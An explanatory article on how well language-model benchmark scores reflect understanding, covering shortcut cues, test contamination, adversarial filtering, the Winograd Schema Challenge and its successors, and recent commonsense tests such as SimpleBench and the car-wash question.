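A low consistency score can simply reflect low accuracy, because a model that is often wrong will seldom get a whole contrast set right. On one test about time, RoBERTa's consistency was only 8.0% because its accuracy was low. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) calculates that this was still more consistent than an equally accurate model would be in 95% of cases. Gardner and colleagues point out that passing a contrast set doesn't prove that a model has the ability either, since nobody can write every possible edit.

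### How later models do on these tests

Most of the systems in these results are now obsolete. Entailment tests have also become less common. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Lost in Inference* that developers rarely use them to evaluate large language models, so figures for the newest models are scarce.

The available figures show a lot of progress. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on HANS without any training examples, and it scored 82%. On a sample of the items, McCoy and colleagues measured 76% for crowdworkers and 97% for linguists. Small models can still fail. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), a Gemma 3 model with about a billion parameters scored 52.3%, barely above chance.

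*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports that a small model reached 89.9% exact match on Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, almost level with its 90.7% on ordinary SQuAD. But the model had trained on items of this type, so the result shows that training can remove this weakness, not that the model would resist a new trick. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested GPT-4 without such training. Its F1 fell by 7 points when the passage included two plausible fake paragraphs, and by 14 points with four. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) found that Flan-T5's consistency on contrast sets was still well below its accuracy, even though the Google model had trained on nearly all the datasets involved.

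The most direct evidence on current models comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. They deleted every noun from the test items, which leaves many of them impossible for a person to answer, and measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance).

Qwen3.8-27B, for example, normally scores 88.9% on MNLI. With all the nouns removed, it still scores about 68%, keeping 63% of its advantage over random guessing. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models, it keeps only 29% of its advantage and falls to about 45%. All the models that answer immediately showed this contrast. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept similar shares on both tests, though it was tested on only 400 items from each.

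Either shortcuts or memorised test items could explain the MNLI result. To find out which, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two other models write new items from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026. They told the models to imitate MNLI's style in one group of items and to avoid the best-known cues in another. All eight language models tested kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75%) than on the items written to avoid cues (37 to 57%). Since no model could have memorised either group, the difference points to shortcuts. The order reversed when only nouns and verbs remained, because that deletes small words, such as "not" and "never", that carry many of the cues.

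So current models can still exploit the cues that Gururangan and colleagues described in 2018. But the same eight models also scored between 93% and 98% on the cue-free items when nothing was deleted, so they didn't need the cues. The exact figures are uncertain because these items were fairly easy and most were checked by just one volunteer each, but scores that high would be very hard to get by relying on cues the items don't contain. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a score on such a benchmark neither confirms nor refutes understanding, because a model that uses cues can get the same score as one that draws the inference.

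They also found that models kept 64 to 89% of their advantage on yes/no questions about biomedical research after losing the whole passage that contained the evidence, most likely because the models already knew the answers. This is neither contamination nor a shortcut of the kind described above, but it still means that a model that knows the subject well enough can score well on a reading test without reading the passage.

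### How test questions get into training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways that test questions can get into a model's training data. The test's own files may be on the web, where developers collect training text. Blog posts and teaching materials may repeat the questions. The question-and-answer sets that developers use in later training may contain near copies of them. A developer may also add the test on purpose to get a better score.

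The oldest way to detect whether a model has seen test items in training is to search the training data for runs of words that also occur in the test, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. This method requires access to the training data and misses paraphrases. It can also raise false alarms. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of the OLMo models for runs of 13 words and found the premises of about 72% of the items in ANLI's first round. Those premises come from Wikipedia, so finding them doesn't show that the test itself was in the training data. Only 1 to 4% of the longer hypotheses, which people wrote for the test, turned up.

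Researchers who don't have the training data have to look in the model's behaviour for signs that it has seen the test before. One method checks the words in a test item that the model finds least predictable, since text it has seen should contain few words it finds improbable. Another hides a word and asks the model to restore it. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried this on Qwen3.8-27B, it restored 43 to 70% of the hidden words in sentence pairs, but mostly by copying them from the other sentence in the pair. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23 to 35%, and no benchmark had a notably higher rate than the others. Test-makers can also plant a unique string of characters in their files, and a model that can reproduce the string has seen the file.

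A more direct method is to reword each question and see whether the score drops. A model with the skill should do about equally well on both versions, while one that memorised the original should do worse on the new version. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, first checked this method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated by training them on the test questions. This gave the models an advantage of about 19 points on the original wording. Models trained only on the legitimate training questions showed no such advantage.

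Among 47 publicly released models, the differences were much smaller. The typical model showed no extra advantage on the original wording, and 95% of the differences were at or below 3.5 points. The largest was 16.4 points, for a Qwen model on a test of school mathematics. The models ranked in almost exactly the same order on the reworded questions as on the originals, with a correlation of 0.997.

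That is reassuring about rankings, but less so about comparisons with people. If every model gains five points from contamination, their order stays the same, but they may all pass a human baseline they would otherwise have missed. The 47 models are also fairly old, from the time of Llama 3 or earlier, and don't include the main commercial systems.

Other measurements also point to small effects. Madaan and colleagues trained two models themselves, so they could search all the training data, and found virtually no inflation on five entailment tests. *IronLLM* (2026) removed overlapping items from its tests, and most scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

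These results are compatible with reports of widespread contamination, because test items can appear in training data without raising the score. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites audits that found contamination in over 16% of MMLU for Llama 2, and in up to 91.8% of popular multilingual benchmarks. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) lists seven out of ten open models as contaminated on XNLI, a multilingual entailment test. But a question that appears once among trillions of words may have no useful effect on the model, and the training data may contain only the Wikipedia paragraph behind the question. When an audit finds contamination, its effect on scores still has to be measured.

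### What new and private tests fix

The obvious remedy for contamination is to keep the questions secret or keep writing new ones. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test, publishes its leaderboard but not its questions, because nobody can undo contamination. But outsiders then can't check the questions or reproduce the scores. Secret questions can also still reach a model indirectly, for instance when developers train it on the output of another model that has seen them.

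New questions rule out memorised answers, at least for a while, but they don't rule out shortcuts. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), researchers had GPT-4 write fresh entailment items and then tried classifiers that saw only the hypotheses. The classifiers had trained on SNLI, which people wrote, and scored 64 to 72% on SNLI itself. On GPT-4's new items they scored 82 to 88%. GPT-4 apparently fell into the same habits as the crowdworkers, only more regularly. A test can be completely secret and brand new and still give half its answers away. (The tests built specifically for common sense had their own version of this problem.)

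### Having a shortcut and using it

All this is evidence against taking scores at face value, but people often conclude too much from it. A simple classifier can get 54% on MNLI using only the hypotheses, which shows that the shortcut exists but not that a given model with a score of 90% used it.

Some evidence suggests that better models rely less on such cues. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) took models trained on complete MNLI items and tested them without the premise. One older type of network still got 45% right, but BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet got about 35%, no better than always giving the same answer. The cue alone was not enough to produce these three models' answers, but this isn't conclusive evidence that they rely less on cues. The empty premise may have disrupted their predictions, and they could still use a cue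 when the whole item is there.

Models with similar scores can also differ in how much they rely on shortcuts. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that models with similar scores on MNLI varied widely on HANS. Finding out whether a particular model relies on a shortcut therefore requires testing that model on items where the shortcut fails.

Using a cue isn't always a mistake. "Animal" is a sign of a true hypothesis in SNLI partly because dogs are animals, and Gururangan and colleagues warned that removing such items would also remove good examples of inference. People often rely on cues too. In one experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then wrongly answered that Jerry had played the violin. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys biases that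 models share with people, such as answering the same question differently when it is framed differently, and traces them partly to the human writing that models learn from.

If relying on cues disqualified a reader from understanding, then, most people would fail too. BERT differed from people on HANS in how completely it relied on its cue, word overlap. It was nearly perfect when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but did worse than chance on most of the items where it didn't. Crowdworkers were right 75% of the time when the hypothesis followed and 77% when it didn't, so word overlap apparently didn't cause their mistakes.

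## Why did models pass the tests built to require common sense?

Models passed mainly because the test designers underestimated what a program can learn from text. The designers guarded against programs that count which words occur near each other, but by 2019 programs could judge how well a word fits the whole sentence around it. Flaws in the tests also helped, though researchers still disagree about how much.

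### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, objected that the Turing test rewards deception. A program can get by on jokes and evasions, and two judges who read the same transcript may disagree about it. They wanted short questions with one right answer that any English-speaking adult would find obvious. Their best-known pair is:

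- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. People know that an object fits inside another only if it is smaller, so when it doesn't fit, either the object is too big or the container is too small. Neither sentence states this, and both have the same grammar.

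The pairing makes the test hard to cheat. A program that always picks the nearer noun, or always picks the subject, will give the same answer to both sentences in a pair, so it will get one right and one wrong. The challenge uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so any rule that ignores the changed word scores 50% on average.

A program could still guess the answer from the changed word by checking whether "big" occurs more often near "trophy" or near "suitcase" in a large collection of text. The writers therefore had to choose words that go equally well with both nouns. Levesque and colleagues rejected a sentence in which a racecar zooms by a school bus "because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. They replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They called a schema that passed this check "Google-proof".

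Such sentences were hard to write. Davis wrote most of the published collection in the summer of 2010, at about three pairs an hour. One promising attempt was "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]." It failed because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book". The version researchers usually report results on has only 273 sentences.

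### From 58% to 90% in three years

The challenge ran as a contest once, in July 2016, with a prize of $25,000 for a system that scored at least 90% in both rounds and came within five points of people. Because schemas took so long to write, the first round used 60 ordinary pronoun problems, mostly from books. One was "The donkey wished a wart on its hind leg would disappear, and it did." (The wart disappeared.)

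Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that four teams entered six systems, which scored between 32% and 48%. After the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input files, the best score rose to 58%, or 35 out of 60. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 12 points, so even the best system may have done no better than guessing. No system qualified for the second round, so the contest never used an actual Winograd schema. The organisers planned another contest for 2018 but cancelled it for lack of entrants.

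People had found the material fairly easy. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) tested 197 candidate items on 21 people, who gave the intended answer 91% of the time. The organisers then kept the items on which people reliably agreed.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, collected the later scores on the 273 sentences:

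| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Several language models combined | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, after extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, after training on WinoGrande, a larger set of similar problems | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

Most measurements of human performance fall between 92% and 96.5%, so by the end of 2019 a machine was close to the bottom of that range.

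The earliest of these systems used a very simple method. It replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and let the language model judge which sentence was more probable. A common version scores only the words after the replacement:

score(trophy) = log P("is too big" | "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because the trophy")

The program scores "suitcase" the same way and picks the noun with the higher score. It contains no rules about size or containers. But the probability depends on the whole sentence so far, including "doesn't fit in", not just on how often "big" appears near "trophy". Kocijan and colleagues concede that the original idea of word frequency, the number of Google results for a phrase, was "much too simple a notion".

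### What the designers think went wrong

Davis and Morgenstern helped to create the challenge, and in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* they and their co-authors conclude that it was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but failed as a test of common sense.

The designers' most important explanation is that they confused a task with one way of doing it. People seem to work out what "it" refers to by thinking about trophies and suitcases, so the designers assumed that a machine would have to do so too. Their only argument for this was that they saw no obvious alternative. They also blame the narrow range of the questions. Hardly any schema requires reasoning about what one person believes about another's beliefs, for example, and none concerns ethics. They had also decided not to make systems explain their answers, because nobody knew how to mark the explanations. As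 of 2022, models that picked the right noun often couldn't pick out the right reason for it.

Several colleagues had warned the challenge's designers. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that it would attract clever engineers who would solve it without addressing the problem of understanding. Two months later, the language researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the 72.5% system.

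Some schemas were also not Google-proof. Other researchers found that simple word associations can solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove trees, so the verb alone is enough to tell what "it" refers to.

But this flaw is too small to explain the result. A program that solved those 37 sentences by association and guessed on the rest would score about 57%. *Back to Square One* (2021) checked this more directly by removing the associative sentences, and a RoBERTa model's score fell only from 89.7% to 89.5%.

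### Marking the twins together

In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar, Zhang and colleagues make the most detailed case that the progress was partly an illusion. They argue that the challenge lost its best safeguard by scoring the two sentences of each pair separately. They instead gave a point only when a model got both sentences right, as with a contrast set, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 50% to 25%.

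RoBERTa's score fell from 89.7% of sentences to 79.4% of pairs when it had to get both sentences in a pair right. On WinoGrande, it fell from 71.5% to 58.5%. Mistakes scattered at random would cause drops of about this size or larger, giving pair scores of about 80% and 51%. By the same calculation, a person who got 92% of sentences right would get about 85% of pairs.

RoBERTa made 28 errors on the original schemas, each in a different pair. In each of those pairs, it gave the same answer twice, although the changed word should have reversed the answer. A program that ignored the changed word would do the same. But RoBERTa did this in about a fifth of the pairs and got both answers right in the rest.

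Elazar and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on sentences with essential parts missing. In one version they deleted both nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and in another they kept only "because it is too large". RoBERTa still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. A reader should have to guess without the full sentence, but RoBERTa got up to 65% of these fragments right on the original challenge. It would get that score by answering about 30% of the items from leftover cues and guessing the rest. It got 53% on WinoGrande, so that test had far fewer cues. RoBERTa got both trophy fragments right, and the researchers suspect that it had memorised this much-quoted example from the web.

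Finally, Elazar and colleagues tried to find out what models knew before any training on pronoun problems. They filled in the correct noun, hid the changed word, and had the model choose between "large" and "small". They report that popular models performed at random. That is fair for WinoGrande, where none of the six models got more than 21% of pairs right, against 25% for guessing, but not for the original schemas. There, the largest ALBERT model, a relative of BERT, got 58% of pairs right and RoBERTa got 48%. Without the associative sentences, they still got 55% and 42%. Elazar and colleagues put more weight on WinoGrande because it has fewer cues. But its makers had used a RoBERTa model to remove sentences that were easy for it, so the low scores of RoBERTa and its relatives are partly a result of that filtering.

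### Five harder tests

Researchers at several institutions wrote larger tests between 2018 and 2019, while the original challenge was falling.

CommonsenseQA has about 12,000 questions with five options each. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) quotes one about where on a river a person can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and the wrong options include a bridge and a pebble. HellaSwag gives the start of a video caption or a how-to article and four possible continuations to choose from. PIQA is about using physical objects, such as whether to apply eyeshadow with a cotton swab or a toothpick. Social IQa is about motives and feelings. In one question, Jordan leans towards Tracy to tell her a secret, and the test-taker has to say why.

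*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) is the direct successor to Levesque's challenge. The researchers paid crowdworkers 40 cents for each pair of sentences they wrote. To stop the workers repeating themselves, the researchers had them include a word from a randomly chosen how-to article. Three other workers then checked each sentence. About a third of the 77,000 sentences failed because the checkers chose the wrong answer, found the sentence ambiguous, or could answer from word association alone.

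| Test | Guessing | People | Best model at release | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 88.9% | 55.9% | 89.4% (Microsoft's KEAR, 2021) |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 95.6% | 47.3% | 95.3% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| Social IQa | 33% | 84.4% | 64.5% | 83.2% (UNICORN, 2021) |
| PIQA | 50% | 94.9% | 77.1% | 90.1% (UNICORN, 2021) |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 94.0% | 79.1% | 91.3% (UNICORN, 2021) |

UNICORN is a version of Google's T5 that researchers trained on several commonsense tests at once. On these figures, models outscored people on one of the five tests and came within five points of them on the other four. Developers of the leading models have largely stopped reporting scores on these tests, so the later scores are several years old and are a minimum for what current models could do.

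The human score for WinoGrande comes from the majority vote of three workers, so one worker alone would probably score between 85% and 94%. UNICORN's 91.3% may well be above the average worker's score. GPT-4 got 87.5% after seeing only a few examples.

### How adversarial filtering works

HellaSwag and WinoGrande owe much of their difficulty to adversarial filtering, which means building a test by keeping the items or wrong answers that fool a chosen model and discarding those it handles easily. In HellaSwag, the filter works on the wrong answers:

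1. A language model writes many false endings for each opening.
2. The researchers pick 80% of the items at random and train BERT on them to tell the real endings from the false ones.
3. They run BERT on the remaining 20% and replace the false endings it spots easily with ones that it finds more convincing.
4. They repeat this with new random splits until BERT's score stops falling.
5. People then check that the real ending is still the best one.

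This requires a machine to write the wrong answers and a fresh round of training every time. Sakaguchi and colleagues designed a cheaper version, AfLite, which removes whole questions:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the 53,000 valid questions, then discard those 6,000. Use the model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. Choose 10,000 questions at random and train a simple classifier to guess the right answer from the embeddings. Test it on all the others. Do this 64 times with different random choices.
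3. Give each question a score:

   score = correct guesses ÷ all guesses by classifiers that had not trained on it

4. Remove the 500 highest-scoring questions, but only those that score at least 0.75.
5. Start again from step 2 with the remaining questions, and stop when a round removes fewer than 500 or when fewer than 10,000 questions are left.

The filter left 12,282 questions. One pair it removed describes a monkey that loved to play with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. The classifiers could match the pleasant word "loved" with the pleasant word "exciting". In one pair the filter kept, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had either less or more time to get ready for school.

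The filter removes whatever RoBERTa's embeddings make easy, whether through a shortcut or through relevant knowledge. Anyone who knows that animals play with things they find exciting could also solve the monkey sentence by common sense. Filtering also makes the gap between people and machines look bigger at release. HellaSwag kept wrong endings that BERT misclassified and that people could reject, so the gap between people's 95.6% and BERT's 47.3% isn't surprising. It shows that such items exist, but not how often BERT would fail on everyday situations in general.

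As a side effect, AfLite often removed only one sentence of a pair, which undid Levesque's protection against rules that ignore the changed word. Sakaguchi and colleagues say about a third of the remaining questions have no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. In Elazar and colleagues' rerun, RoBERTa scored 71.5% on development questions with a twin and 78.3% on the whole set, which implies about 84% on questions without one.

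A filter built around one model also goes out of date. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated from RoBERTa's learning curve that a model would need over 118,000 training questions to reach the human score. Within two years, UNICORN, a larger model with extra training on other commonsense tests, had closed most of the gap to the human score. Sakaguchi and colleagues had half expected something like this, since they recommended that test-makers keep changing their tests as models improve.

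### Answers that don't depend on the question

If HellaSwag measures common sense about situations, a model should need to read the situation to answer. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) removed the opening or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. More than 65% of the models' answers stayed the same. The researchers also found many typos, ungrammatical sentences, misleading openings and items with more than one equally good ending. They released a cleaned subset, GoldenSwag, which keeps only about 1,500 of the roughly 10,000 validation questions.

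The wrong endings are the likely cause. A language model from 2018 wrote them, and many are odd whatever comes before them, so a modern model can often reject them without considering the context. Rejecting an absurd ending takes some knowledge of the world, but HellaSwag is supposed to measure whether a model can work out what happens next in a particular situation.

In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded WinoGrande's validation sentences so that the missing noun came at the end. All ten models in their main comparison did worse on the new versions, by 6 to 12 points. LLaMA 2 70B, for example, fell from 78% to 70%, and the largest OPT model from 69% to 58%. Scores fell for every type of knowledge tested, whether physical, social, numerical, temporal or spatial. Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande scores overstate how well models reason.

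The rewording also changed the scoring. On the original sentences they scored each option by the probability of the words after it, as in the trophy formula above. When the noun came last, no words followed it, so they scored the probability of the noun itself, which also depends on how common the noun is. They suggest that this difference could explain the drop. The absolute numbers are also questionable. They measured 66% for the largest Gemma 2 model, for which Google had reported 83.7%, and 74% for a smaller one. All these models are now old, so the results don't show how current ones would do.

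Their check for memorisation is more convincing. They searched the public training data of LLaMA 1 and found 22 of the 1,267 validation sentences, mostly in academic papers that quoted them as examples. The models did not do significantly better on those 22. On a sample of 100 of the original Winograd schemas, however, rewording lowered the same ten models' scores by 18 to 32 points. The scoring method changed in the same way for both tests, so the larger drop on the older one suggests that models had become familiar with its exact wording. That is plausible, because one large public training set contains 58% of the schemas.

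These problems are common. Ernest Davis (2023), in *Benchmarks for Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, listed 139 tests of common sense, of which 102 use text, 18 images, 12 video and 7 simulated physical environments. He found that the tests are often flawed and that many aspects of common sense have no test at all, so researchers had no reliable way to measure how much of it a system had. As a partial remedy, he thinks it is worth the effort to make sure that every item is good.

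### Do people agree on what is common sense?

All these tests have an answer key, which assumes that people agree on the answers. *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024) tested that assumption by collecting judgments from 2,046 people on 4,407 varied claims. It defines a claim as common sense to the extent that people agree about it and know that others agree. A claim doesn't fully qualify if everyone believes it but expects to be in the minority.

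They then looked for the largest shared body of belief, meaning a fraction *p* of people who all agree on a fraction *q* of the claims. Only a small fraction of people agreed on more than a small fraction of the claims. Plainly worded, factual claims about everyday physical reality scored highest. People who were good at reading others' feelings tended to have more common sense by this measure, but age and gender made no difference.

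Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments*, treated language models as extra respondents in the same kind of survey. Most models scored below the median person, in contrast to the near-human scores on HellaSwag, and smaller open models did surprisingly well against the largest commercial ones. But the survey measures how well a respondent matches and predicts popular opinion, so a well-informed model would lose points for rejecting a popular mistake. The result therefore shows that the models did not answer like typical members of the public, but they could still know that trophies go inside suitcases.

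This disagreement matters less for the trophy sentence than for a test like Social IQa, where reasonable people can differ about what Tracy would feel. In an example from Kocijan and colleagues' own collection, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, but now Charlie acts as though it never happened, and "he" is very hurt in one version and very ungrateful in the other. The example might not work well in a country where college is nearly free. Test-makers deal with this by discarding items on which people disagree, as WinoGrande's did. The scores then describe the part of common sense that is shared, at least among the crowdworkers who checked the items.

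### Bad tests, or real knowledge?

One interpretation is that the tests were broken and the scores mean little. HellaSwag is the best evidence for this, since most of its answers didn't depend on the question. The early models also needed many training questions. RoBERTa scored only 59% on WinoGrande after training on 800 questions, and it needed 41,000 to reach 79%. Elazar and colleagues point out that nobody can learn common sense one fact at a time. A model may learn from a training sentence about a steel house that steel is hard, but it won't learn anything about styrofoam.

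The other explanation is that models learned much of the knowledge that the tests sampled. The known cues in the original schemas could account for a score of about 65%, well short of 90%. ALBERT solved most pairs in Elazar and colleagues' version with no training on pronouns. GPT-3 came close to the best trained system without any fine-tuning, although its training text included some of the schemas. Sakaguchi and colleagues also found that a RoBERTa model trained only on WinoGrande scored 84% on COPA, a differently formatted test of cause and effect. They took this to suggest that some commonsense knowledge had carried over, but warned that shared flaws in the tests could produce the same result.

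In 2022, Kocijan and colleagues suggested a better test, in which a system reads a long document and answers questions in its own words. Leelawat and Griffin have since run something similar with a detective board game. The player reads a case of 1,900 to 4,000 words in instalments and writes out a solution. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5%, though they did worse on the longer cases. A shortcut in multiple-choice options can't explain this result, because there were no options. But the result may not extend to everyday common sense, because Kocijan and colleagues expected machines to find it harder to know what happens to a pot that someone knocks off a counter than to solve a murder.

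The first reading is probably right about many of the scores from 2019, and the second about most models since GPT-3. A model can learn common sense from text that never states it, though it was reasonable to doubt this because people seldom write down what everyone knows. For example, many people have complained that a sofa was too big for the van or a drawer too small for the files. A model that learns to predict those complaints has to keep track of which thing goes inside which, even if nobody writes that the contents must be smaller than the container.

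A model might still be able to use such a fact only in the form it was trained on. Kocijan and colleagues point out that a person who understands the trophy sentence can use the same knowledge to pack a suitcase, follow a film in which somebody packs one, or write a program for a robot that loads boxes. Pronoun tests check only one use of that knowledge, so when a model fine-tuned on pronouns passes them, this is weak evidence that it can use the knowledge in other ways.

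## Do models still trail people on everyday questions put in words?

The best models have probably caught up with the average person on the best-known text test of everyday reasoning. They still do badly on some kinds of question, and anyone who collects those questions can build a test on which even new models score poorly. People now disagree mostly about how much such collections prove.

### SimpleBench

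As models approached the human score on HellaSwag and similar benchmarks, people who doubted the models' scores began to write questions that targeted newer models' weaknesses. SimpleBench, which Philip of the YouTube channel AI Explained started in 2024, has multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, plus trick questions. According to an early version of the SimpleBench page, English speakers could score over 90%, while leading models scored less than 50%.

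Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *SimpleBench* that the benchmark has 213 questions with six options each, so guessing would score 16.7%. Each model answers the whole set five times, and its score is the average. The standard prompt tells the model that it is an expert at reasoning and always picks the most realistic answer.

| Date | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
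| 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| Until June 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| | *Average of nine people* | *83.7%* |

Progress was uneven. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro led the runner-up by 14 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored a few points below the older GPT-5. Doroshenko, who reports benchmark records in a newsletter, noted the change of leader in June. The September score comes from *SimpleBench* (2026), where Tabbit, a web browser maker, copied the leaderboard as it stood on 8 September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro was just behind with 86.5%, and GPT-6 Astra was a tenth of a point below the human average.

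The project has changed its own page to match. Its subtitle used to be "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models", and SimpleBench has now crossed out "Still Surpasses". It has also crossed out the claim that people outperform every tested model. (The introduction still describes a test on which ordinary people beat the best models.)

### How firm is 83.7%?

The nine people were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 randomly chosen questions. That makes 225 answers. With the same formula as for SuperGLUE's human scores, the 95% margin is

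1.96 × √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.048,

or about 5 points either way. The average for people like these could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 88.5%. Every top score since Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6% falls in that range. Models may have passed the average person before June 2026, or they may not have done so yet.

Even this margin of error is probably too small, because it treats the 225 answers as independent when they came from only nine people. One careless participant would spoil 25 answers. The best of the nine scored 95.4%, according to Tabbit (2026), so a strong individual may still be well ahead of Fable 5.1, but 25 questions are too few to establish that either.

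Getting a better human baseline would take little work. To reduce the margin of error to the 2.9 points that separate Fable 5.1 from the human average, the project would need a little over 600 answers, or about 25 people answering 25 questions each, and more if people differ a lot in ability. The rise from 41.7% to 86.6% is solid evidence that models improved on these questions, but until someone collects those answers, the comparison with people is roughly a tie.

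### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. Jo (2026) reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that the thread about it on the technology forum Hacker News ran to 943 comments.

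A few days later, Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company that provides access to many models. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. With one try each, 11 models got it right. With ten tries each, five got it right every time and 33 never did. Nearly all the wrong answers gave the same reasons, that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel.

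Some of the right answers rested on bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose "drive" on its first try, but only because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than a short drive. In the next ten tries, it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

A common objection was that people would fail too, so Wunderlich had the company Rapidata ask 10,000 of them. He found that 71.5% chose "drive", far fewer than he had expected. Seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten tries. The survey's margin of error is below one percentage point, but respondents only had to press one of two buttons and had little reason to think hard, while the models had to justify their answers in writing. The other 28.5% probably wouldn't all walk to a car wash in real life. Still, the survey shows that many adults get the question wrong in an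 online poll.

Some newer models still get the question wrong. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* later polled 35 models, of which 22 chose "walk" and 12 chose "drive". Many of the 35 were old, so the totals are weak evidence about progress. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 correctly chose "drive", but Opus 4.6's successor, Opus 4.7, recommended walking. Grok 4 also got it wrong, though it had been right ten times out of ten in February. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which can search the web, chose "drive" and added that the question was a known benchmark called the "car wash test".

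The instructions that come with the question also strongly affect the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the sequel to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a short reasoning framework called STAR. The model was right in all 100 tries when the prompt contained only that framework. When the framework was placed inside two longer prompts like those in commercial products, the model was right in 0 of 20 tries with one and 6 of 20 with the other. So the model could work out that the car has to be there, but whether it did so depended on unrelated text in the prompt.

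### BrainBench

One question can't show how widespread a weakness is. For *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) wrote 100 questions, five for each of 20 known ways that models go wrong. One question is whether to google troubleshooting steps or call the internet provider when the internet connection is down. Tang tested four Claude and four GPT models in early 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking (a setting that lets the model reason at length before answering), scored 80.3%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini scored 39.7%.

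The models averaged 40% on the two hardest categories. One has questions like the car wash, where an object has to make the trip too, and the other has questions about what a person can see from a given position. The averages include the two GPT-4o models, which were already old and scored zero on the car-wash category. Without them, the average in that category is 53%, and the best model got 73%.

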